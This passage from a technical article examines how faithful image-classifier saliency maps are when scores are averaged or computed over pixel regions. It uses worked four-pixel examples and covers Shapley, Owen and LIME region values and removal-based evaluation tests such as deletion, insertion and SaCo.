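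Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a related limit for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w,x\rangle)$:

$$\big\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\big\| \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The map can change quickly only if the activation function $H$ is sharply curved or the weights $w$ are large. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments that combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer and adds the blurred maps to the originals, so that the network learns with the blur in place.

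Their networks also lost accuracy. On Imagenette, accuracy was 96.3 per cent with ordinary training, 70.8 per cent with adversarial training, and 66.6 per cent with adversarial training and blurring. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 90.9, 80.5 and 80.8 per cent, so the loss there came from the adversarial training, not the blur.

The maps improved only in some respects. Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, a removal test in which higher scores are better. On Imagenette, the raw gradient scored 0.13 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and 0.19 when blurring was added to adversarial training. For Integrated Gradients, adding blurring gave slightly lower scores than adversarial training alone on two of the three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much the maps change relative to small changes in the network's output. By this measure, the ordinary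 network had the steadiest maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps less steady, and blurring reversed only part of that loss.

Smoothing the map achieves little once the network is smooth. SmoothGrad's gap on the Imagenette network fell from 0.104 with ReLU to 0.005 with SoftPlus. On Yeh and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, SmoothGrad reduced infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35. The two teams used different references, and both found that smoothing the map matters most for networks with rapidly changing gradients.

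Retraining is an option only for someone who can choose which network to use. A SoftPlus or adversarially trained network is a different classifier that may rely on different parts of the image, and its clean gradient map is faithful only to that classifier. An auditor explaining why an existing ReLU network mislabelled a photograph still has to work with that network's original gradient.

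## What theory says about grouping pixels into regions

Averaging the scores inside a region removes only the differences between its pixels, so simple algebra is enough to work out what the coarser map loses. Averaging doesn't change the map's predictions for tests that remove whole regions, but the averaged map can be badly wrong when a test removes only part of a region.

### A four-pixel example

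Suppose a classifier has four pixels in a row and the score

$$f(x) = 4x_1x_2 + 3x_3 - 3x_4.$$

Every pixel has the value 1, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. The full image scores 4 and the blank image scores 0. Pixels 1 and 2 affect the score only when both are present, like two halves of a shape that the classifier recognises only when it is complete. Pixels 3 and 4 change the score in opposite directions.

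Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the four pixels scores of 2, 2, 3 and −3, which are also their Shapley values. Averaging within the regions {1,2} and {3,4} turns this map into 2, 2, 0 and 0, with region totals of 4 and 0. The table compares both maps with a blurred one, in which each pixel's score is half its original score plus a quarter of each neighbour's. For a pixel at the edge, its own original score replaces the missing neighbour's. For each map, the predicted drop in the classifier's score is the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

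| Pixels removed | Actual drop | Pixel map | Averaged map | Blurred map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averaged map is exactly right whenever a whole region is removed, but it does not show that two pixels each move the score by 3. Similarly, the region score of 0 for the earlier "balanced" classifier did not show that its pixels had opposing effects.

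### Averaging as a projection

Let $a$ be the pixel map and $Pa$ the averaged map, which gives every pixel in a region $S$ the region's mean score $\bar a_S$. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so

$$\|a-Pa\|^2 = \sum_S\sum_{i\in S}(a_i-\bar a_S)^2 = \sum_S |S|\,\mathrm{Var}_S(a),$$

$$\|a\|^2 = \|Pa\|^2 + \|a-Pa\|^2.$$

The first line gives the squared distance between the two maps as the sum over regions of each region's size times the variance of its scores. The second line is Pythagoras' theorem, so averaging is an orthogonal *projection*. $Pa$ is the closest to $a$ of all maps with one score per region, and averaging again changes nothing. In the example, region {1,2} adds 0 to the squared distance because its scores are equal, and region {3,4} adds 2 × 9 = 18.

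Now let $R$ be the set of removed pixels. If $R$ consists of whole regions, then

$$\sum_{i\in R}(Pa)_i = \sum_{S\subseteq R}|S|\,\bar a_S = \sum_{i\in R}a_i,$$

so the averaged map predicts the same drop as the pixel map. It follows that infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual drops, is also the same for both maps if every perturbation removes whole regions. The two predictions can differ only if $R$ cuts through a region, and each such region changes the prediction by the number of removed pixels times the gap between their mean score and the region's mean.

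If a test removes each pixel independently with probability one half, the mean squared difference between the two maps' predictions is exactly a quarter of the squared distance between the maps, $\|a-Pa\|^2/4$, which is 4.5 in the example. Within-region variance therefore measures how much averaging changes the predictions for a test that removes pixels scattered over the image, but it is irrelevant to a test that removes whole regions.

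Averaging preserves wrong predictions as well as right ones. In the example, the raw gradient is 4, 4, 3 and −3, so it predicts a drop of 8 when pixels 1 and 2 are removed. That is twice the actual drop, and the prediction is still 8 after averaging.

The attributions also have to be in units of the score before averaging. Those of Integrated Gradients already are, but raw gradients must first be multiplied by the pixel values. If two pixels have gradients 3 and 1 and values 1 and 0, the gradients predict that painting both black lowers the score by 3. Averaging the gradients before multiplying gives each pixel a gradient of 2 and predicts a drop of 2. The two predictions agree if all the pixels in a region have the same value, which favours superpixels of uniform colour. Taking absolute values before averaging is worse. Pixels 3 and 4 of the main example would both score 3, and the map would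 predict a drop of 6 where there is none.

Blurring doesn't guarantee this, because it moves score across region boundaries. In the example, it moves a quarter of a point from region {3,4} to region {1,2}, which makes both predictions slightly wrong. But the blurred map is much closer to the pixel map than the averaged one is, with a squared distance of about 5.4 compared with 18, and it does better on pixels 3 and 4 separately. Closeness to the pixel map is therefore a poor guide to how well a coarse map predicts the effect of removing regions.

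### Pixels that act together

All three maps are wrong about pixel 1, and better attributions would not solve the problem. Removing pixel 1, pixel 2 or both lowers the score by 4. To predict all three drops exactly, a pixel map would need $a_1=4$, $a_2=4$ and $a_1+a_2=4$, which is impossible. For any $a_1$ and $a_2$, the absolute errors of the three predictions add up to at least 4. The raw gradient puts the whole error on the joint removal, and Integrated Gradients splits it between the two single removals.

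Treating pixels 1 and 2 as one region avoids the contradiction because it leaves one removal to account for instead of three. Removing the region causes a drop of 4, which a single number can describe. Interactions between pixels in the same region cause no problem as long as those pixels are always removed together.

But the region boundaries have to be in the right place. Suppose the regions are {1,3} and {2,4}. Removing the first lowers the classifier's score by 7, and removing the second lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 4. No two region scores can predict all three drops by addition, because 7 and 1 add up to 8, not 4. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores within each region gives 5 and −1, which correctly predict only the drop from removing both.

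Within-region variance doesn't detect this problem. The squared distance between the pixel map and the averaged map is 13 for the bad regions and 18 for the good ones, so choosing regions to minimise that distance would favour the bad ones. A partition can fail by grouping pixels with opposing effects or by splitting a group of pixels that act together. Superpixel algorithms group pixels by similar colour and texture, which doesn't directly prevent either failure.

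A coarser map can also more easily be exact on whole regions, because it has fewer possible removals to predict. Ten regions allow 1,023 different removals, and four allow 15. A single region covering the entire image, with a score of $f(x)-f(0)$, predicts its only possible removal perfectly but contains no information about location.

### The gain in stability

The projection formula also describes what averaging gains. Gong and colleagues compare a trained network's gradient map $a$ with the map $a^*$ of an ideal network, one with unlimited training data and no training error. Their superpixels depend only on the image, so both maps have the same regions. Applying the formula to the difference between the maps gives their identity,

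$$\|a-a^*\|^2 - \|Pa-Pa^*\|^2 = \sum_S |S|\,\mathrm{Var}_S(a-a^*).$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging cannot move the two maps further apart. How much closer they get depends on how the training errors vary inside a region. If the errors are independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over 100 pixels leaves about one hundredth of their variance. If every pixel has the same error, averaging removes none of it. Gong and colleagues expect the errors to be nearly independent because a superpixel algorithm uses neither the network nor the labels.

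The left-hand side compares two averaged maps, so the identity concerns stability. If the goal is to recover the ideal network's pixel map, the comparison is with $a^*$ itself, and averaging helps only if the errors vary more within regions than the true scores do. Suppose training noise changes the scores of pixels 3 and 4 from 3 and −3 to 4 and −4, a squared distance of 2 from the ideal pixel map. Averaging sets both scores to 0, which removes the error but also the real difference between the pixels, and the squared distance rises to 18.

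Gong and colleagues extend the result to *uniform stability*, a limit on how much a map can change when one training example changes. They prove that averaging never worsens this limit, and that the limit also bounds the gap between a map's error on training images and its error on new ones. They conclude that averaging reduces the gap, but the two results only show that averaging lowers the limit on the gap, which doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks.

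Their definition also lets us interpret the averaged gradient as the rate at which the score changes when someone spreads a small amount of extra brightness evenly over a region. In a region of 100 pixels, each pixel gets a hundredth of it. For pixels 3 and 4, that rate really is zero. An averaged gradient map is therefore perfectly faithful to small, uniform changes in each region's brightness.

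For methods that hide parts of the image, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a different kind of stability bound. Suppose the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two images, and the fill-in is a fixed baseline image. Then for occlusion and Shapley values,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

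where $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $d$ is how many there are. Scoring 64 regions instead of 50,176 pixels reduces $\sqrt d$ from 224 to 8, which makes the bound 28 times smaller.

The improvement comes entirely from having fewer scores. Dividing both sides by $\sqrt d$ gives a limit of $2L\|x-x'\|$ on the typical change in one score, at any level of coarseness. Grouping may still help in relative terms, because 64 scores are larger on average than 50,176 scores with the same total. The bound also assumes that both images have the same regions, which a superpixel algorithm doesn't guarantee after even a small change to the image. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases.

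### Models that add up groups

Instead of explaining an existing classifier, a developer can build one whose output is a sum of contributions from parts of the image. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, call such a classifier a *self-attributing neural network* and write its output as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m \theta(x)_i\,h(x_{G_i}).$$

Here $G_i$ is a group of features, such as pixels or patches. The term $h(x_{G_i})$ depends only on that group, and the coefficient $\theta(x)_i$ can depend on the whole image. Their product is the group's contribution $\alpha_i$.

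Their theorems measure how well the contributions at one image predict what happens to a target function $f^*$, the function the network should learn. The *deletion error* for a set $S$ of removed features is

$$\Big|f^*(x)-f^*(x_{\neg S})-\sum_{G_i\cap S\neq\emptyset}\alpha_i\Big|,$$

where $x_{\neg S}$ is the image with the features in $S$ set to zero. A group loses its entire contribution if the removal touches any part of it. The *insertion error* starts from a blank image and counts a group's contribution only once the whole group is visible. Adding up the errors over every possible set $S$ gives the total error.

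You and colleagues prove lower bounds on these totals for models in which every group is a single feature. One bound covers deletion when the target is the product of all the features, and another covers insertion when the target is the sum of two overlapping products. They write the search for the best contributions as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which any feasible solution of a companion problem gives a lower bound on the error. In the cases they solved, with 2 to 20 features, the bounds rose roughly exponentially, and they conjecture that this growth continues.

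For the single product, the minimum total can be worked out exactly. All features play the same role, so giving them equal scores is as good as any other choice, and the smallest possible total deletion error for $d$ features is

$$\binom{d}{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1.$$

With two features this is 1, and multiplying by the coefficient gives the 4 in the four-pixel example. It grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching 184,755 with 20.

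But 20 features also have 1,048,576 subsets, so the average error per subset is about 0.18, less than the 0.25 for two features. The total error grows because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The errors for particular subsets are more informative than the total. One optimal solution gives each of the 20 features a score of 0.1, so it correctly predicts a drop of 1 when any ten features disappear. When only one feature disappears, it predicts a drop of 0.1, but the actual drop is still 1. Single-feature scores for a large product can therefore be fairly accurate about the effect of removing half the image but almost useless for predicting the effect of removing one small part.

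A low insertion error is much easier to achieve for the same target. You et al. show that a map that assigns zero to every feature has a total insertion error of at most 1, because the product stays at zero until the last feature is inserted. A map with no information can therefore have a low insertion error.

You et al. interpret the lower bounds as a limit on how well single-feature models can perform, but the bounds don't directly limit accuracy. Since the coefficients can depend on the whole image, such a model could in principle return the correct output for every image and still have contributions that mispredict the effect of removing features.

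Suitable groups reduce both errors to zero. If the target is a sum of $m$ terms, each of which becomes zero when any feature in its group is zero, $m$ groups are enough. For the four-pixel function, the groups {1,2}, {3} and {4}, with contributions 4, 3 and −3, correctly predict the effect of every possible removal, including the removal of pixel 1 alone.

No ordinary region map can match this result, because it relies on the all-or-nothing rule for reading the contributions and allows groups to overlap. The groups also have to fit the target. Any function of pixels that are either on or off is a sum of such terms, but it may need nearly $2^d$ of them, so the theorem doesn't establish that a few groups can describe a real image classifier. It also doesn't show that a superpixel map of an existing network is faithful, because it concerns models that use the groups to compute their output,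 not maps made afterwards.

### The Sum-of-Parts model

Building on these results, You and colleagues designed a model that turns an existing network into a self-attributing one in three steps. First, an attention module, a trainable component that weights the patches of an image by relevance, selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20 per cent of the patches. The existing network, unchanged, then classifies the image once for each group, with all other patches masked. Finally, a second attention module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the model outputs the weighted sum of the results for each group. Training uses only the image labels, so the model has to find useful groups without examples of good ones.

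They tested it on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, using a vision transformer as the existing network. For comparison, they converted ordinary saliency maps into self-attributing models by keeping only the top 20 per cent of features as a single group.

| Model | Error rate | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 0.097 | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 |
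| Top features from SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Top features from LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| BagNet, an earlier patch-based model | 0.501 | 0.314 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-attributing models, but it made nearly three times as many mistakes as the transformer inside it. Their predictions must differ on at least 17 per cent of the images, so the groups cannot explain the original transformer. The groups' overlap with object outlines is evidence only that they are plausible.

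Several groups seem necessary. Performance levelled off at five groups, and cutting them to two raised the error rate by 6 percentage points. You and colleagues also checked whether the shapes of the groups reveal the label, which would make the contributions misleading. A separate network given only the group masks guessed the label correctly 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With masks from one of the converted saliency methods, it was right 13.4 per cent of the time.

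The weighted contributions add up exactly to the model's output, so the decomposition is faithful in that sense. But removing a group from the photograph may not lower the output by that group's contribution. The attention modules compute the groups and weights from the image they receive, so changing the image can change them. The sum also doesn't show how the transformer uses the patches inside a group, and a group can cover a fifth of the picture.

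### Shapley values for regions

Shapley values raise a different problem, because two natural ways to compute them for a region can give different answers. One is to compute a value for each pixel in the region and add them up. The other is to treat each region as a single player that is present or absent as a whole.

Suppose the score is $x_1x_2x_3$ and all three pixels equal 1. The score stays at 0 until the last pixel is added, so that pixel gets all the credit. Each pixel comes last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The pixels' Shapley values therefore sum to 2/3 in region {1,2} and 1/3 in region {3}. If the regions are the players instead, each comes last in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

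In general, pixel sums divide the credit for a product of pixels according to how many of those pixels lie in each region, while region-level Shapley values divide it equally among the regions that contain any of them. If a product has 99 pixels in one region and one in another, the pixel sums are 0.99 and 0.01, and the region-level values are 0.5 each.

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) shows that summing players' values gives the same result as merging the players into one when players interact only in pairs. The four-pixel function has only a pairwise interaction, so both methods give 4 and 0 for the good regions and 5 and −1 for the bad ones. The methods can differ only when three or more pixels interact jointly, which is surely common in deep image classifiers.

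They also propose a third way to score a group, the *Union Shapley value*. It removes the group's members one at a time, recalculates the Shapley values after each removal, and adds up the value each member had just before its removal. They argue for it with a game in which A and B together produce one unit and C and D together produce another. Removing A and C destroys both units, while removing A and B destroys only one, but summing and merging give both pairs a value of 1. The Union Shapley value is 1 for A and C and 1/2 for A and B, so it correctly ranks A and C higher.

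For the three-pixel product, all three methods differ from the actual effect of removing or revealing a region:

| Measure | Region {1,2} | Region {3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of pixel Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values with regions as players | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Union Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Drop when the region disappears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score with only this region visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

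With two regions, the region-level Shapley value is always halfway between the last two rows. A Shapley value averages over many situations, so it may not match the effect of any single removal.

Another drawback of treating regions as players is that a region's score can depend on how the other pixels are grouped. In the three-pixel example, region {3} scores 1/2 when the other two pixels form one region and 1/3 when they are separate, although the image and the classifier are the same. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, in work on valuing training data. In a data market, a supplier can exploit it by splitting its data among several shell companies. In a saliency map, redrawing the background regions can change the score of a dog's head.

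Lee and colleagues prove that, given the standard Shapley axioms adapted to groups, only the sum of individual Shapley values avoids the problem. The core of the proof keeps one group whole and splits everything else into single members. Those single members must have the same scores as when everything is split, and all scores must add up to the same total, so the group's score must equal the sum of its members' values. Lee and colleagues call this consistency between partitions "faithfulness", but the sums can still mispredict what happens when a region is removed.

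Pixel sums take a lot of computation for large images. Lee and colleagues offer a fast algorithm that estimates a group's sum directly, but it assumes that each added data point matters less as the set grows. This assumption is reasonable for training data, but in an image the last pixel of a shape may determine the output.

Several papers from 2026 use the *Owen value*, which scores regions and pixels in one calculation. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes an outer game, in which each bloc (here, a region) joins as a unit, and an inner game, in which the members of one bloc (its pixels) join one at a time. For the three-pixel product, pixel 3 gets 1/2 and pixels 1 and 2 get 1/4 each, so the pixel scores in each region add up to that region's Shapley value. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) restates the theorem that only the Owen value has this property and also meets Shapley's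 fairness conditions inside each bloc.

The drawback is that three pixels with identical roles no longer have identical scores, because the scores depend on where the boundaries lie. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to several levels, for example from a car and its background down to single pixels, and *ShapBPT* (2026) applies it to a tree of regions derived from the image. Both depend on a good hierarchy, just as a single-level map depends on good regions.

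### What LIME computes for a region

LIME also hides whole superpixels, but it divides the credit for interactions differently again. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive the scores that LIME approaches as the number of altered images grows. For a linear classifier with pixel weights $\lambda_u$, the score of superpixel $J$ is

$$\beta_J = \sum_{u\in J}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),$$

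where $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its fill-in. This is exactly the sum of the pixel contributions, so for a linear classifier it makes no difference whether a method scores the region as a unit or adds up its pixels.

They also studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and all the others score 0. If the shape covers parts of $p$ superpixels, each of them scores about $1/2^{p-1}$. This is because LIME's score, when all altered images count equally, is the average output with the superpixel present minus the average output with it hidden. The detector can return 1 only if the other $p-1$ superpixels are also present, and each is present half the time.

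When a shape is split between two superpixels, LIME gives each a score of 1/2, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape. When the shape is split among ten, each scores about 0.002, although hiding any one of them lowers the classifier's output from 1 to 0. Region-level Shapley values would be 0.1 each. Cutting an image into finer superpixels can therefore make an important shape nearly disappear from LIME's map.

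Garreau and Mardaoui also tested how closely LIME matches Integrated Gradients summed over the same superpixels. For each of 1,000 images per network, they measured the overlap between the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for random choices.

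A value of 0.35 corresponds to sharing between two and three of the five superpixels. For the deeper networks, switching between hiding a region and adding up its pixel scores changed about half of the highlighted superpixels.

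## How region-removal tests score a coarse map

A removal test hides parts of an image and checks whether the classifier's output changes as the saliency map predicts. Some tests use only the order of the map's scores, while others use their size. Most remove pixels in batches that are set without regard to the map's regions. When thousands of pixels share one score, these details can determine whether a map does better or worse than random numbers.

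### Deletion and insertion

*Deletion*, which Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, call the most widely known of these tests, sorts the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. It replaces the top few with a fill-in, runs the classifier, replaces the next few, and usually continues until the whole image is gone. With $N$ steps, the area under the resulting curve is

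$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps. A low area is good, because it means that the class score collapsed soon after the highest-ranked pixels disappeared. *Insertion* starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

Suppose a classifier takes four pixels, each with the value 1, and computes the class score $6x_1+2x_3+2x_4$. The correct pixel map is 6, 0, 2, 2. Averaging it over the regions {1,2} and {3,4} gives 3, 3, 2, 2, which ties pixels 1 and 2. The table shows the class score as pixels are deleted one at a time.

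| Pixels removed | Pixel map | Region map, pixel 1 first | Region map, pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The region map is exactly right about regions, since hiding {1,2} causes a 6-point drop and hiding {3,4} causes a 4-point drop. Deletion still gives it a worse score than the pixel map, by an amount that depends on the order in which tied pixels are removed. Removing pixels in random order gives an average area of 3.75, so an unfavorable tie-break makes the region map look worse than a random ordering.

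Deletion also ignores the size of the scores. A "flattened" map of 2.1, 0, 2, 2 implies that pixel 1 matters hardly more than pixel 3, when it matters three times as much. The map still gets the same area as the correct one, 1.5, because it ranks the pixels in the same order. Insertion also depends only on order, so Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, could train a network to produce rankings that do well on both tests. During training they rank the cells of a changing grid instead of single pixels, partly to stop the network from finding pixel-level shortcuts. Good deletion and insertion scores are weak evidence that such a network's maps are faithful, because the network was trained to achieve them.

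### Most important or least important first

Deletion can also start with the lowest-scoring pixels. This tests whether the classifier can do without the pixels that the map ranks as unimportant, so a high area is good. In the example, the pixel map scores 6 and the region map scores 3.5 or 5, again depending on how the tie is broken.

Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the most important pixels first is the same test as deleting the least important first, because keeping the top $k$ pixels means removing all the others. This holds only if both tests fill in removed pixels the same way and continue until every pixel has been inserted or deleted. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion at 15 per cent of the pixels to avoid testing the classifier on images very different from its training images.

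For a classifier that adds up its pixels, the two directions agree. The pixel map in the example beats a random order by 2.25 in both. Real classifiers often have redundant evidence, such as when either eye is enough to recognise a face, and then the directions can conflict. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on three datasets. Integrated Gradients ranked best on three tests that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on one that removes the least important pixels first.

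Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the conflict between removal orders also depends on what replaces the removed parts. With patches from random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked best of three methods when the most important parts were removed first, and worst when the least important were removed first. With content generated by a diffusion model, the two results were reversed.

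Their remedy, the *symmetric relevance gain*, is the area between the two curves. A fill-in that damages the image more lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. With this measure, the rankings became consistent across 40 ways of hiding parts of an image. The measure doesn't resolve ties, however. If the example is scored pixel by pixel, the gain is 4.5 for the pixel map and either 2.5 or −0.5 for the region map, depending on how ties are broken. Blücher and colleagues avoid such ties by removing whole superpixels.

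The names of these tests are confusing. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) report two "deletion" scores. Lower is better for one, but higher is better for the other, which removes the least important pixels first.

### Ties and step size

Running the classifier after removing each pixel takes too long for a photograph, so tests remove pixels in batches. For a 224×224 image, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, remove 1 per cent of the pixels at a time, or 502. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, remove 1.8 per cent, about 900 pixels. Wu and colleagues use steps of 10 per cent, about 5,000 pixels, for the older tests in their comparison.

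A cell of a 7×7 map covers 1,024 pixels. If each step removes 1 per cent of the image, the first step removes about half of the highest-scoring cell. The pixels in that cell are tied, so the map does not determine which half is removed. Software that keeps tied pixels in storage order removes the cell row by row from the top, while software that shuffles them removes pixels scattered across the cell. If each step removes 10 per cent, it covers nearly five cells, so the test cannot measure whether those five are ranked in the right order.

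In the four-pixel example, removing two pixels per step gives the region map an area of 2, whichever tied pixel comes first, and the pixel map an area of 1. Removing all four at once gives every map an area of 0. The best step for a coarse map is therefore one whole region. If the step must be smaller, averaging the result over many random tie orders at least removes the effect of chance. That average is 3.25 for the region map, slightly better than a random ranking.

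Interpolating a Grad-CAM map to full size leaves few pixels with identical values, but it doesn't solve the problem that ties cause. The interpolation formula then sets the deletion order inside each cell, so part of the deletion score measures the formula.

WaFR, the method of Danese and colleagues, has a similar difficulty. It fits a sparse model to the classifier's responses when random patches are hidden, and the fit often gives many patches a score of exactly zero. To rank these patches, WaFR adds a second, denser estimate from the same responses and gives it a small weight. This estimate contains real information about whole patches, but WaFR also blurs it, and the order within a patch comes from the blur.

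Ties can make two tests disagree about whether a map has improved. Trędowicz and colleagues search for a small mask whose pixels are enough to preserve the classifier's output. When they ran the search for 500 steps instead of 50, the area score for removing the least important pixels first rose from 64.9 to 68.3, an improvement. But when they kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels and filled in the rest, the longer search lowered the class probability from 79.6 to 73.1 per cent. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. If a mask picks out much less than 10 per cent of the image, the rest of the top 10 per cent consists of pixels that it barely ranks.

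### Solid blocks and scattered pixels

The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Danese and colleagues scored 13 methods that work by hiding parts of the image, along with two maps that contain no information about the classifier, one made of random scores and the other a smooth blob in the centre of the image. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. Its last column is a correlation between scores and output changes, explained below.

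| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 |
| Centre blob | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 |

Occlusion, which here hides one 32×32 square at a time, does worse than random scores on deletion but far better than random on the other two tests. Four of the 13 methods do worse than random scores on deletion, and 11 do on another network, VGG16. All 13 do better than random scores on insertion on both networks.

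A coarse map can do worse than random pixel scores on the deletion test, probably because deleting random pixels damages every part of the picture at once. Deleting the regions that a coarse map ranks highest removes solid blocks and leaves the rest of the picture intact. Such a loss is therefore weak evidence against the coarse map. A fairer control would assign a random score to each region, so that both deletions remove blocks of the same size.

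Insertion has the opposite bias, because a solid block of restored pixels can form a shape the classifier recognises, while the same number of scattered pixels may not. Photographs also tend to have their subject near the middle, which helps explain why the centre blob does so well. Two of the 13 methods scored below the blob on ResNet-50 insertion, so any broad map can easily beat random scores on this test.

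In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency in networks that label every pixel of an image. A method related to Grad-CAM that produces broad maps had the highest insertion gain on both of their datasets, at 0.281 and 0.123. A method that hides grid squares had the lowest, at 0.097 and 0.031, although it did best on deletion. The gains varied widely between runs, and the 0.281 figure had a standard deviation of 0.196. Sakib and colleagues decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

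### Tests that use the size of the scores

*Sensitivity-n* compares the sizes of scores and output changes. It removes a random set $R$ of $n$ pixels, records the drop in the class score, and repeats this for many sets, 100 in the version that Gevaert and colleagues use. The result is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual drops,

$$r\Big(\sum_{i\in R} a_i,\; S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\setminus R})\Big),$$

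where $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image without the pixels in $R$. A perfect correlation requires the predicted drops to be proportional to the actual ones, apart from a constant. Multiplying every score by 100 changes nothing, so the test cannot tell whether the map is in the right units. Infidelity can, unless the tester first rescales each map to fit, as Yeh and colleagues did.

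*μFidelity* removes random patches instead of random pixels and uses Spearman's correlation, which replaces both lists of drops with their ranks. The size of the scores then matters only if it changes which set of patches has the larger total.

Averaging within regions doesn't change the predicted drops for whole regions, so it affects these correlations only if the removed pixels or patches cover only part of a region.

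Wu and colleagues developed another test, SaCo, because they objected to removing pixels cumulatively. By the time deletion reaches the lowest-ranked pixels, the others are already gone, and the classifier may have nothing left to recognise. In their example, a photograph of a linnet (a small finch), removing the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three maps they tried, including a random one.

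SaCo sorts the pixels by score and divides them into $K$ bins of equal size, usually ten. It hides one bin at a time, restoring the others, and records the drop in confidence. Then it compares every pair of bins. If $s_i$ is the total score in bin $i$, and bin $i$ ranks above bin $j$, the coefficient is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i-s_j|}.$$

The sign is positive if hiding bin $i$ lowers the confidence at least as much as hiding bin $j$, and negative otherwise. $F$ runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about 0.

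The next table shows the results of these tests for the three maps of the four-pixel classifier. The correlations use every single pixel or every pair of pixels, and the last row gives the result of deleting whole regions in order of their mean score.

| Test | Pixel map (6, 0, 2, 2) | Region map (3, 3, 2, 2) | Flattened map (2.1, 0, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by pixel (lower is better) | 1.5 | 2.5 or 4 | 1.5 |
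| Sensitivity-n, single pixels | 1 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation, pairs of pixels | 1 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| SaCo, four bins | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SaCo, two bins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion by region (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The flattened map passes deletion by pixel. Sensitivity-n detects that the sizes of its scores are wrong, but the rank correlation barely does. Summing the flattened scores by region makes the error serious, because the sums rank {3,4} ahead of {1,2}. Deletion by region then gives the map the worst result of the three.

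SaCo does not detect the error. Wu and colleagues argue that a larger difference in scores should go with a larger difference in effect, but their formula checks only whether each pair is in the right order, and uses the size of the score difference to weight the result. If every pair is in the right order, $F$ is 1 whatever the sizes are.

The region map's SaCo score is 0 with four bins, the same as a random map's, and a perfect 1 with two. With four bins, the comparison between pixels 1 and 2 doesn't affect the score, because tied bins have no weight, but ranking pixel 2 above pixels 3 and 4 lowers it. With two bins, each bin is exactly one region.

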